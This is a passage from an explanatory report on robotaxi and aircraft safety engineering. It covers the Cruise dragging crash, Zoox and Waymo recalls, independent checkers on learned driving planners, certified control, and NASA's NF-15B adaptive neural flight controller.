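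To use the camera image, the software had to find a pair of legs in an unusual position, recognise them as part of a person and follow them from one frame to the next. The wheel check needed only four rotation counts, which should nearly match when a car moves slowly in a straight line. It also did not depend on the faulty track of her position.

The check still stopped the car by luck, since it detects malfunctions in the car, not people under it. It triggered after about four seconds of movement, and the car took another three seconds to halt from no more than 7.7 mph, although Exponent says that the check caused an "immediate stop". Koopman matches this to a milder grade in Cruise's own scheme, in which the car slows gradually. Without the check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A much more sensitive threshold could have stopped it sooner, but would probably also have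 stopped cars unnecessarily on ice or loose gravel.

### No fault found

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident "would never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver". When Cruise announced the reports, it said that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman, but Exponent had found only that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

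Koopman agrees that the Nissan's driver behaved badly, but argues that a robotaxi has to respond reasonably to dangers that other people create. Cruise employees had described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable to expect cannot replace methodical safety engineering. The absence of a fault suggests a functional insufficiency, in which the system does what its designers specified but the specification is not good enough.

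The two sides disagree more about which facts matter than about the facts themselves. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on. "No software fault" is also a narrow finding, since the same investigation identified a mislabelled map. Koopman's framing is more useful for preventing another crash, because an engineer who looked only for broken parts would have found nothing to repair and returned the car to service.

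In January 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, closed its investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians without reaching a formal conclusion. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) explains that the case was closed because Cruise had issued the recall and no longer had any cars on public roads. The recall dealt only with what a car does after a collision, so it did not address how cautious the cars were beforehand. NHTSA did note that in all five collisions with pedestrians in Cruise's data, the car had tried to avoid the person.

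### Waiting for a person to decide

Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that waiting for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move after the impact would have prevented the dragging entirely. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. A short wait would have given them a chance to intervene.

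The remote operators might not have understood what they were seeing. According to Cruise's interview notes, one operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and saw and heard "the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not verify this account, and the remote staff initially described the crash as a minor collision. But a car that cannot move without permission stays stationary even if the operator is unsure what happened or slow to realise that somebody is underneath, and staying stationary was the right outcome here. Emergency workers later asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed the pedestrian.

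Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded cars encouraged Cruise to automate the pull-over. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents caused by stopped robotaxis. In 2023, about ten stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, one obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a fatal shooting. The paper relies largely on news reports and public hearings, so it does not show how often stopping causes harm, but it does show that a car which stops whenever it is unsure can also endanger people. A pause of several seconds after a collision with a possible pedestrian would disrupt traffic much less and be needed far less often.

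### What a minimal risk condition leaves out

Cruise designed the pull-over to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. According to *Minimal risk condition*, an entry from the British standards body BSI, the form of this state depends on where the vehicle is and what has gone wrong. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. The vehicle therefore has to diagnose its situation before choosing how to stop. That is especially difficult after a collision, when somebody may be too close for the sensors to see and the software's last record of them may be wrong.

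Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that a car may reach a minimal risk condition, the least risky state available, and still be in an unacceptable position, for example on the edge of a busy road. They are mainly concerned with what happens after the car reaches that condition. Under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation.

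Even the stricter rule might not have helped in San Francisco, because it covers leaving a minimal risk condition but not the movement needed to reach one. Cruise's software did not treat the first stop as a minimal risk condition, so the car moved again to reach one. To cover a collision, the rule would have to apply from the moment of impact.

Reporting requirements can have the same gap. New United Nations rules for automated driving use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises changes that the engineering society SAE proposed to the draft's reporting rules in April 2026. SAE noted that the draft required manufacturers to report a vehicle's failure to reach the condition when necessary, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other road users along the way. A crash with injuries would presumably be reportable on other grounds,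 but a near miss during a pull-over might not be, even though it could give engineers a warning before anyone was hurt.

### Other cars that moved off

The recall applied only to Cruise. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) reports that eight months after the crash, a car from its competitor Waymo hit a metal barrier while turning and then tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, which pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. Bauranov also finds cases in NHTSA's incident database of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets, but does not say how many or whether pulling over was the cause. The barrier incident is the closest parallel to the Cruise crash because the Waymo car also tried to pull over with something caught on it.

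Bauranov proposes that when one company's cars show a dangerous behaviour, regulators should require every other operator to test for it. Aviation regulators do something similar when they find an unsafe condition in aircraft. Such testing becomes more pressing as fleets drive more miles. Waymo had logged 200 million miles by February 2026. At the rate Cruise estimated for its own software, that distance would produce between 2 and 20 collisions like the one in San Francisco. Waymo's software is different and its rate may be far lower, but a hazard that one company considers very rare can still recur in a large fleet.

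Zoox, another robotaxi company, found a related problem in May 2025. An e-scooter rider ran into one of its empty, stationary cars in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox paused its driverless operations and recalled the software on 270 vehicles.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the movement to a gap in detection. A car that was stationary, about to set off or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of a person lying in certain places right next to it and drive away. In San Francisco in 2023, Cruise's software had also lost track of a person lying close to the car, but that car moved because its collision logic selected a pull-over, whereas Zoox describes a car resuming its journey. A better rule for choosing between pulling over and staying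 put might therefore not have prevented the Zoox incident.

Zoox argues that the same danger does not arise at higher speeds because its software is very unlikely to lose track of a person while the car is moving, and because a separate system, running in parallel, detects impacts and notifies remote staff to take a closer look. This system is distinct from the independent collision check that Zoox applies to its driving plans. The impact detector addresses one of the weaknesses in Cruise's design because it can raise an alarm even when the main software has lost track of the person.

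It is less clear how much the detector protects somebody lying beside a stationary car. The Zoox vehicle moved off even after the scooter hit it. Zoox does not report whether the detector registered that impact, or whether an alert keeps the car stationary until staff respond. An alert that did not stop the car from moving would have done little to help the woman in San Francisco, since Cruise's remote staff were already connected while the car was dragging her.

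## Zoox, Waymo and NVIDIA: independent checks on a learned driving plan

A second system with its own view of the road might have corrected Cruise's software when it lost track of the pedestrian. Several companies now use such a system to check each planned path, or trajectory, which it can reject or replace before the car follows it. Their designs differ in how much the checker shares with the planner and how much of the checker is learned.

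### What the companies have built

Zoox's main software locates the car, perceives its surroundings, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path and controls the car. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, Zoox's own account reprinted by CleanTechnica, describes an extra layer of collision checking that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether the planned path is safe or whether to intervene. *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022), a Zoox patent application, describes a similar secondary system that can also take control of the car to avoid a collision. The application does not prove that Zoox's cars on the road use that design.

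The Zoox checker is partly learned. Zoox's job notice *Software Engineer* (2026) says the checker's perception processes raw sensor data with a mixture of "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning". The checker looks for near-collisions along the car's intended path and has little computing power. Zoox calls the main software its main AI system but does not say how much of the planning is learned.

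At Waymo, a generative model produces the trajectories and a separate onboard layer validates them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls this layer an "AI-based safety system" that checks every trajectory against traffic laws and hard limits based on physics. The layer uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as "a hard backstop". Waymo does not explain what the car does instead.

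NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end system, in which a neural network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions, does the core driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and limits. In its product description, NVIDIA calls this second stack "safety-certified" and says it has its own perception and planning. NVIDIA does not explain there how the car settles disagreements between the two stacks, a question Volvo and Uber also left open at Tempe. The CLA's system is Level 2 driver assistance, so a person must supervise it at all times, whereas Zoox and Waymo carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

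| | Checker | Own perception? | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | collision check | yes | partly |
| Waymo | onboard validation layer | not stated | at least partly |
| NVIDIA | classical safety stack | yes | not stated |

### When the checker is learned too

A checker is independent of a planner to the extent that the two do not fail in the same situations. Suppose that a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 plans, and that the checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If their failures are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in ten million plans. Now suppose that one in ten of the planner's mistakes has a cause that also blinds the checker, such as a pedestrian whom the shared perception software left out. The checker misses all of those, so the share it misses rises to

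0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

and a dangerous path gets through about eleven times as often as before. Making the checker ten times better at everything else would then reduce the total by only about 7 percent.

This arithmetic applies whether or not the checker is learned. Two hand-written programs that read the same list of objects will both miss any object that the list omits, while two neural networks with different inputs and training data may well make different mistakes. However, a learned checker brings back the problem of verifying a neural network, which runtime assurance was meant to avoid, so its makers have to rely on testing instead.

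Waymo's design raises both concerns. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a foundation model, a large network that Waymo adapts to several tasks. One part of it generates the car's trajectories and also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The onboard software is a smaller version with a similar structure. If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, an error early in the network could corrupt both the plan and the check. Limits such as how hard the car can turn would still hold because they do not depend on recognising anything, but a collision check depends on knowing where other people are. Waymo calls the layer separate and rigorous, and it may have other inputs, but the company has not explained how much the layer shares with the planner.

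The same question arises in Waymo's testing. The company also has a "Critic", a learned system that looks for bad driving in simulations and road logs. Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". It derives both the Critic and the driving software from the same foundation model.

Zoox's checker has its own perception but takes its data from the car's sensor suite, so smoke or dirt that obscures those sensors could affect both the checker and the main driving system. In June 2026, an empty Zoox car encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports that Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because of the incident. The incident does not show that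 the collision check failed, because even an independent layer that looks for imminent collisions may not reject a path through smoke until something solid appears.

### The Zoox braking recall

Two crashes in April 2024 led to a recall for the opposite fault, unnecessary braking. Both involved Toyota Highlanders that Zoox had fitted with its driving system, each with a safety driver on board. Zoox described the crashes in a chronology it later filed with NHTSA.

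On 24 April in Las Vegas, a car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist behind, who was apparently speeding up to overtake, ran into the car. On 28 April in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another car and crossed from its left side to its right. The car's software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist hit the car.

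NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) confirms that both cars were driving autonomously, in daylight and in conditions Zoox had designed the system for. Both motorcyclists had minor injuries. In its letter to Zoox, *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), NHTSA pointed out that each car had braked for a road user who was not ahead of its front edge. Such braking most endangers people behind the car, who cannot reasonably anticipate it.

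Braking for someone approaching from behind can cause the collision it is meant to prevent. A motorcycle 10 m behind a car and travelling 5 m/s faster will draw level in 2 seconds, and its rider may be about to pass safely. If the car brakes at 0.4 g, the threshold for hard braking in NHTSA's letter, the rider has only 1.3 seconds to react or steer clear.

Zoox took what it called interim containment measures within a day of each crash. It released corrected software to its test cars on 30 July and to its driverless robotaxis on 7 November. It told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred since 28 April and that neither had ever occurred on the robotaxis. Its preliminary view was that neither was a defect or an unreasonable safety risk, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was slight.

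In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA analysed the system's hard braking more widely and concluded that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The document does not describe the two collisions other than those that prompted the investigation.

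Zoox decided on 6 March 2025 to file a recall, "in light of NHTSA's position" and to promote transparency. Recall 25E-019 covered 258 vehicles and two faults. One could occur when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk, and the other when a motorcyclist or cyclist was approaching rapidly from behind (Claims Journal, 2025). By the time of the recall, every affected car had already had the new software for four months, so the recall mainly put the faults on the public record. NHTSA closed its investigation on 31 March, citing the recall and data showing that the update had resolved the problem.

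The filings attribute both faults to "the Zoox ADS software", meaning the automated driving system as a whole, and do not identify which layer braked. The main planner could have braked because it mispredicted the cyclist's or motorcyclist's path, or the collision check could have overruled a good plan. Wording such as "incorrectly anticipated a collision" fits either explanation. NHTSA had asked for the system's predicted paths and its confidence in them, which would help show which layer braked. But Zoox's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the regulator to withhold a further set of answers about perception, prediction, planning and control. The recall is therefore good evidence that false alarms can injure people, but not that an independent checker caused these false alarms.

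### Why most interventions are false

Even a very accurate checker will usually be wrong when it intervenes, because dangerous plans are rare. Suppose a checker examines ten plans a second for about 278 hours of driving, or ten million plans, and ten of them are dangerous. If it rejects 99 percent of the dangerous plans and one in 10,000 of the safe ones, it will reject about ten dangerous plans and about 1,000 safe ones.

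| | Plans | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | about 10 |
| Safe | 9,999,990 | about 1,000 |

Only about 1 percent of the rejections are correct. In general, if a fraction p of plans is dangerous, the checker catches a fraction s of those, and it wrongly rejects a fraction f of the safe ones, then the share of correct rejections is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

When danger is rare, this share depends mostly on how p compares with f. Half of the rejections would be correct only if the checker wrongly rejected about one safe plan in a million. (Successive plans resemble each other, so in practice the thousand false rejections would come in bursts and the car would brake needlessly less than a thousand times.)

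A checker whose rejections are usually wrong can still be worth having. If one false rejection in 1,000 leads to an injury, and half of the dangerous plans would have caused one, the checker causes about one injury and prevents about five. If the planner then improves until only one plan in ten million is dangerous, the same checker still causes about one injury but prevents only half of one, so it does more harm than good. Engineers who improve the planner therefore also have to keep reducing the checker's false alarms, or make its interventions gentler.

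One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second rejection before acting. This delays the response by a tenth of a second and would almost eliminate false alarms if errors were independent from one plan to the next, but whatever confused the checker is usually still there at the next check. Designers may therefore want a longer wait, which can be dangerous, as Uber's one-second suppression of braking at Tempe shows. Another way is to give the checker a narrower job, such as looking only for imminent collisions, which leaves other dangers to the planner.

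Zoox's next recall followed a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when an empty robotaxi travelling at over 40 mph collided with a passenger car. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the hazard as a vehicle that edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep going, plan its path accordingly and be unable to respond in time. The report does not mention the collision check, but if the check was running, it did not prevent this crash.

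The affected software was on the road from 1 August 2024, two days after Zoox released the braking fix to its test cars. Zoox does not connect the two, and the timing may be a coincidence. But a change that makes a car less ready to brake needs testing for dangers the car now misses, as well as the false alarms it was meant to remove. A later Zoox recall also concerned a missed danger, as cars could move off without detecting a person lying beside them.

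Zoox combines needless braking and missed dangers in one estimate, the number of miles its cars will drive for each collision, injury or death. New software must meet a target for this estimate before release. This is a sensible way to compare the two errors, since both eventually cause injuries. Zoox acknowledges that such an average is a poor guide to rare emergencies, so it also tests those in simulation, where the car must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. The Next Web notes that Zoox publishes neither its current estimate nor how much safer than a human its target is. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that the framework is the company's own method, not an independent certification.

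### SafetyNet, an early test on real streets

Companies rarely publish how much a checker worsens everyday driving, but Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, did so in *SafetyNet* (2021). They put a rule-based layer behind a learned planner and drove a car using both through San Francisco.

The planner was a neural network trained to imitate 300 hours of expert human driving. It took in the positions and types of nearby road users, a detailed map, the traffic lights and the intended route, and produced a trajectory. The fallback layer then made three kinds of check.

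- Could the car physically follow the trajectory, within limits on acceleration, jerk and steering?
- Was it legal? The layer rejected plans that ran a stop sign or red light, took another road user's right of way or left the drivable surface.
- Did it come too close to the predicted position of anyone else, in distance or in time?

The car followed the trajectory if it passed. Otherwise, the layer generated alternatives that kept to the lane and either held a speed, held a distance or made an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on each alternative and chose the acceptable one closest to the network's original plan. This resembles a safety filter, but the layer chooses from a list instead of calculating the smallest possible correction.

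The team compared the planner with and without the layer in simulations built from 80 hours of recorded driving.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The layer increased "passiveness", meaning that the car fell behind the recorded human driver and was travelling more than 5 m/s slower. Uncomfortable braking became much rarer, so a fallback does not have to brake hard. The improvement probably came from the layer's limits on jerk and acceleration, which were mostly set for comfort and so ruled out the network's roughest plans.

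The 95 percent reduction is large partly because the planner was poor. On its own, the planner collided about once every 11 miles, counting as a collision any approach within 5 cm of an obstacle, another road user or the edge of the road. With the layer, it still collided about once every 217 miles, which is far too often for a driverless car. The simulated traffic was also simple, because other road users could brake or speed up but not leave their recorded paths.

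With the rule-based layer running, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which shows how much of the safety came from the rules. Vitelli and colleagues go too far in concluding that their method makes it safe to deploy immature planners, because some collisions remained.

On the road, the layer was in control for about 7.9 percent of the driving time over more than 150 miles, with safety drivers supervising. In simulation, the team traced many of the layer's interventions to real mistakes by the network, which cut corners too closely and treated buses as car-sized. This weak planner often produced dangerous plans, so a much larger share of the interventions was probably justified than in the ten-million-plan example.

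SafetyNet's safety layer used explicit rules, but it shared the planner's perception system and relied on a prediction module for where other road users would go. In one simulated failure, the planner had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer's fallback path left too little room because the layer did not limit how close the car could get to the line and did not fully allow for uncertainty in the predictions. SafetyNet's checker was thus easier to inspect than the partly learned ones at Zoox and Waymo, but less independent than Zoox's.

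### Certified control: making the planner supply the evidence

A checker could avoid this choice if it did not have to interpret the world. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design in which the planner provides evidence that its plan is safe, and a small, verified program only checks that evidence. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

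They start from three properties that a monitor should have: it should be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor cannot have all three in a self-driving car. For example, lidar, which measures distance with laser light, also picks up reflections from falling snow. A simple monitor that brakes when a small share of the lidar points is close will brake for snow, but one that waits for a large share may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle is hard to verify.

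In certified control, the planner may use any method to remove the snow, including a learned one. It then submits a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of the original lidar points. The sensor signs each point cryptographically, so the planner can leave points out but cannot invent them. To approve a plan to drive straight on, the monitor checks that

1. every point is at least the car's stopping distance away,
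2. the points extend across the whole lane, from side to side and from top to bottom, and
3. no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set size.

Each point shows that the laser beam travelled at least that far without hitting anything. Any obstacle wider and taller than the gaps between beams would have blocked at least one of them.

Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers a faulty or malicious planner that tries to hide a mailbox. The monitor rejects the certificate if it includes any points on the mailbox, because they are too close, and also if it omits them all, because that leaves a hole where the mailbox stands.

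Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates with the confetti removed, and it stopped the car when the planner wrongly removed plastic cables that represented fallen branches. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepared the certificate, and the team proved it correct by hand. The signatures were not yet running on the car, but separate tests suggested that signing and checking 100 points would take only 1.4 milliseconds.

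With one setting that Richmond considers, the monitor can guarantee only that there are no obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph. That is enough to rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Requiring denser points would help if the sensor can supply them, but checking would take longer. The monitor also cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it will stop the car on an empty road if the planner fails to produce a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues admit that unnecessary stops are more of a problem when stopping is itself dangerous.

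Moving traffic poses a deeper difficulty, because lidar points can prove that a stretch of road is empty now but not where a motorcyclist will be in two seconds. The faults in the April 2024 crashes and the April 2025 crash concerned what somebody would do next. A certificate could include assumptions about how other people behave, and Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules of that kind, but the monitor would then check the plan against assumptions as well as measurements.

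### One network or two systems

Waymo justifies a separate layer by arguing that nobody can see how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car cannot reload a bad answer as a chatbot user can. Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates.

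Establishing trust through mileage alone is also slow. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate is below the human rate, and they add that any change to the code invalidates the count. Evidence about a separate checker can remain valid after such changes.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems that they say can reason in a humanlike way. Part of the case for such systems comes from Waymo, which found its collection of specialised modules unmaintainable and replaced many of them with a few large models. Waymo now prefers to let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what matters. The crashes at Tempe and San Francisco support that preference, since in both an apparently hand-written rule turned a wrong label into a wrong action. A network trained as a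 whole would not need such rules, although it could make mistakes of its own that are harder to find. A second system that checks the planner also raises false alarms, which matter more as the planner improves.

Waymo has a commercial interest in the standards it recommends, which Axios observes favour a company with years of testing behind it. Axios adds that rapid progress in AI could still prove there is a faster way. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, which is strong evidence for its system as a whole. That figure does not show how much the validation layer contributes, because Waymo has not published how often the layer rejects a plan or how often those rejections are correct.

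A company can train a planner end to end and still check its output, so the choice between end-to-end training and independent checks is less absolute than the public argument suggests. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end network with a classical stack. Waymo trains its model as a whole but has it produce explicit objects and road features, partly so that other software can validate them. A checker with its own perception needs only the planned path from the planner. A network that outputs steering commands moment by moment, with no planned path, is harder to check because the checker must work out where the car is going. For a car with no driver, the case for a separate check is currently stronger than the case against it, provided the company measures the checker's false alarms as carefully as the planner's mistakes.

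## NASA's NF-15B: a neural network inside a fighter's flight controls

Zoox and Waymo check a finished driving plan before the car follows it. NASA combined learned and conventional software more closely in 2006, when it flew a modified F-15 fighter whose neural network corrected a conventional flight controller's commands and kept learning in flight. A pilot flew the aircraft throughout, so the network was not a full planner, but its unverified commands passed through conventional software that could limit them or shut them off. NASA's engineers published detailed results, including flights in which the network made the aircraft harder to fly.

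The Intelligent Flight Control System project, at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California, aimed to help pilots land damaged aircraft. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues write in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the pilots who have managed this were usually very skilled and very lucky. A conventional controller tolerates some change in how an aircraft behaves but performs worse as the change grows. NASA wanted a neural network to readjust the controller without any information about what had broken.

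### The control loop

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes what happens when the pilot moves the stick.

1. A reference model converts the stick position into the pitch or roll rate that a well-behaved aircraft would produce.
2. A conventional compensator compares this rate with the measured one. It calculates a correction from the current error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing.
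3. The neural network calculates a second correction.
4. The software combines the two corrections with the acceleration from the reference model. It then runs a simplified model of the aircraft backwards to find the control-surface positions that should produce the total.

In the notation of Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues, who tested the system in a simulator,

commanded acceleration = reference acceleration + compensator's correction − network's output.

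The network's weights are the only learned part. Roll, pitch and yaw each have a separate small network, with six, seven and ten inputs, and each output is simply the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The learning rule adjusts the weights 80 times a second:

change in weight = −G × (error × input + damping) × 0.0125 s.

G sets how fast the network learns, and the damping restrains the weights' growth. The minus signs in the two formulas cancel, so the correction grows in the direction that reduces the error. Some weights have the same effect as turning up the compensator. Others create new links between axes, such as a pitch correction that depends on the roll command.

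The designers restricted the learning by capping the size of each weight and giving each input to the learning rule a dead zone, a range of small errors that the rule ignores. To size the dead zones, they simulated fairly aggressive manoeuvres with a healthy aircraft and added 20 percent to the errors they saw.

### The floating limiter

According to Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS*, the network ran on a single computer, while the control laws ran on four redundant channels. NASA's main worry was a hardover, a sudden and sustained command for a large deflection.

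The first monitor switched the network off if the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles and accelerations. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe a simulated hardover in which this monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft on to about 10.5 g. As with the cart and the wall, the threshold made no allowance for what happened after the trip, so the monitor acted too late. In a similar roll test, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its threshold.

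NASA therefore added a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. The limiter kept the peak in the same pitch test to about 2.3 g.

- The limiter keeps a window around the network's current command. Within the window, the command can change at any speed.
- The window slowly follows the command, so the network can still make a large, gradual change, such as rebalancing a damaged aircraft.
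- A command that moves quickly in one direction reaches the edge of the window and can then change only as fast as the window drifts. The limiter also signals the network to stop learning.
- If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the limiter disconnects the network and the aircraft reverts to its conventional control laws. A command beyond a fixed outer limit also disconnects it.

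In flight tests, Bomben and colleagues saw no needless disconnections during normal flying, but the limiter disconnected the system a few times during aggressive flying. Bosworth also attributes the only safety disconnections to very aggressive pilot inputs. Neither source gives a count. The pilots had deliberately disconnected the system during hard turns and rolls, and found the transitions mild. But a pilot reacting to real damage may well fly aggressively, and could lose the network's help when it is most needed.

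### Handling with and without the network

In one kind of test, NASA simulated a failure by having software freeze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. The software held the surface at its trim position (the setting for steady flight) or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Pulling the stick then produced half the usual pitching force and made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

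Two pilots flew at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. In one task they held a close position beside an F-18, moved away and then returned. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings below 4 fall in the best of three bands, and a 7 falls in the worst. Without a failure, both pilots rated precise tracking a 2.

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
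|---|---|---|---|
| trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network generally improved the response in pitch, and in one of pilot A's flights it also cut the unwanted roll by about 30 percent. But pilot B twice had a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it. The results were also mixed when the pilots tracked a target in a 3 g turn. Pilot A's rating for getting onto the target improved from 5 to 3 with the surface frozen at trim, but pilot B's ratings for precise tracking worsened from about 3 to 6 with it frozen at −2°.

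The pilots were learning too, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Pilot A rated the same failure 5 on the first flight and 3 on a later one, both times without the network. During formation flying, the pilots unconsciously began moving the stick diagonally, which countered the unwanted roll. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots, who would face the severe failures without first practising on milder ones.

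The network did better at restoring lost stability. The NF-15B has canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, that move with the angle of the airflow to keep the aircraft stable. In the second kind of test, the software reduced or reversed that movement. When the movement was reversed at half strength, the two pilots' ratings for precise tracking in formation improved from 3 and 4 without the network to 2 with it. Pilot B's roll ratings in the 3 g turn still got slightly worse.

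Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports stability margins from later flights, with the canards reversed at one and a half times their normal strength. Without the network, the gain margin was 1.7 decibels, so a further drop of about 18 percent in the strength of the control loop would have made the aircraft unstable. With the network, the margin was 5 decibels, which allows a drop of about 44 percent. These margins are stronger evidence than the ratings because they do not depend on a pilot's opinion.

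### Why the aircraft oscillated

To find the cause of the roll oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The main cause was a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. It reduced the unwanted pitching from roll commands, but it also distorted the roll response.

Another weight, in the roll network, could have offset the distortion. In the model, moving it from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored a normal roll response with no apparent drawback. In flight, the learning rule left it almost unchanged. The flight recordings show that even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, where they did not trigger learning. The designers had added the dead zone to stop the network from overreacting, but it also stopped the network from correcting a problem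 it had helped to cause. Shrinking the dead zone would help, but would also make the network more sensitive to small errors.

*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) describes a deeper flaw. One of the network's inputs was the compensator's output, which the software calculated from the same error that drove the learning. The input and the error therefore usually had the same sign, and their product kept pushing that input's weight in one direction. Messages between the network and the flight computer also took four or five cycles, or 50 to 63 milliseconds, so every stick movement produced some error that no weight could remove. As the weight grew, the controller reacted more strongly and the aircraft oscillated, which produced more error and increased the weight further.

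In simulations by Burken and colleagues, the network improved control with a frozen stabilator. The simulations used prerecorded stick movements, so they could not have revealed a pilot-induced oscillation, which requires a pilot who responds to the aircraft.

NASA then redesigned the network so that it no longer used the compensator's output as an input and had one dead zone per axis instead of one per weight. The new network also learned more slowly during large manoeuvres, let unused weights shrink and corrected sideslip directly. In rolls from side to side with the stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or worse with the first network, and 7 with the new one. For precise tracking in formation, the average ratings were 4 without a network, 5 with the first and 3 with the new one. The pilots disagreed widely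 about the first network, which pilot A rated 3 and pilot B rated 7 in roll. Burken and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive rating would need more data.

### Learning from an error it cannot correct

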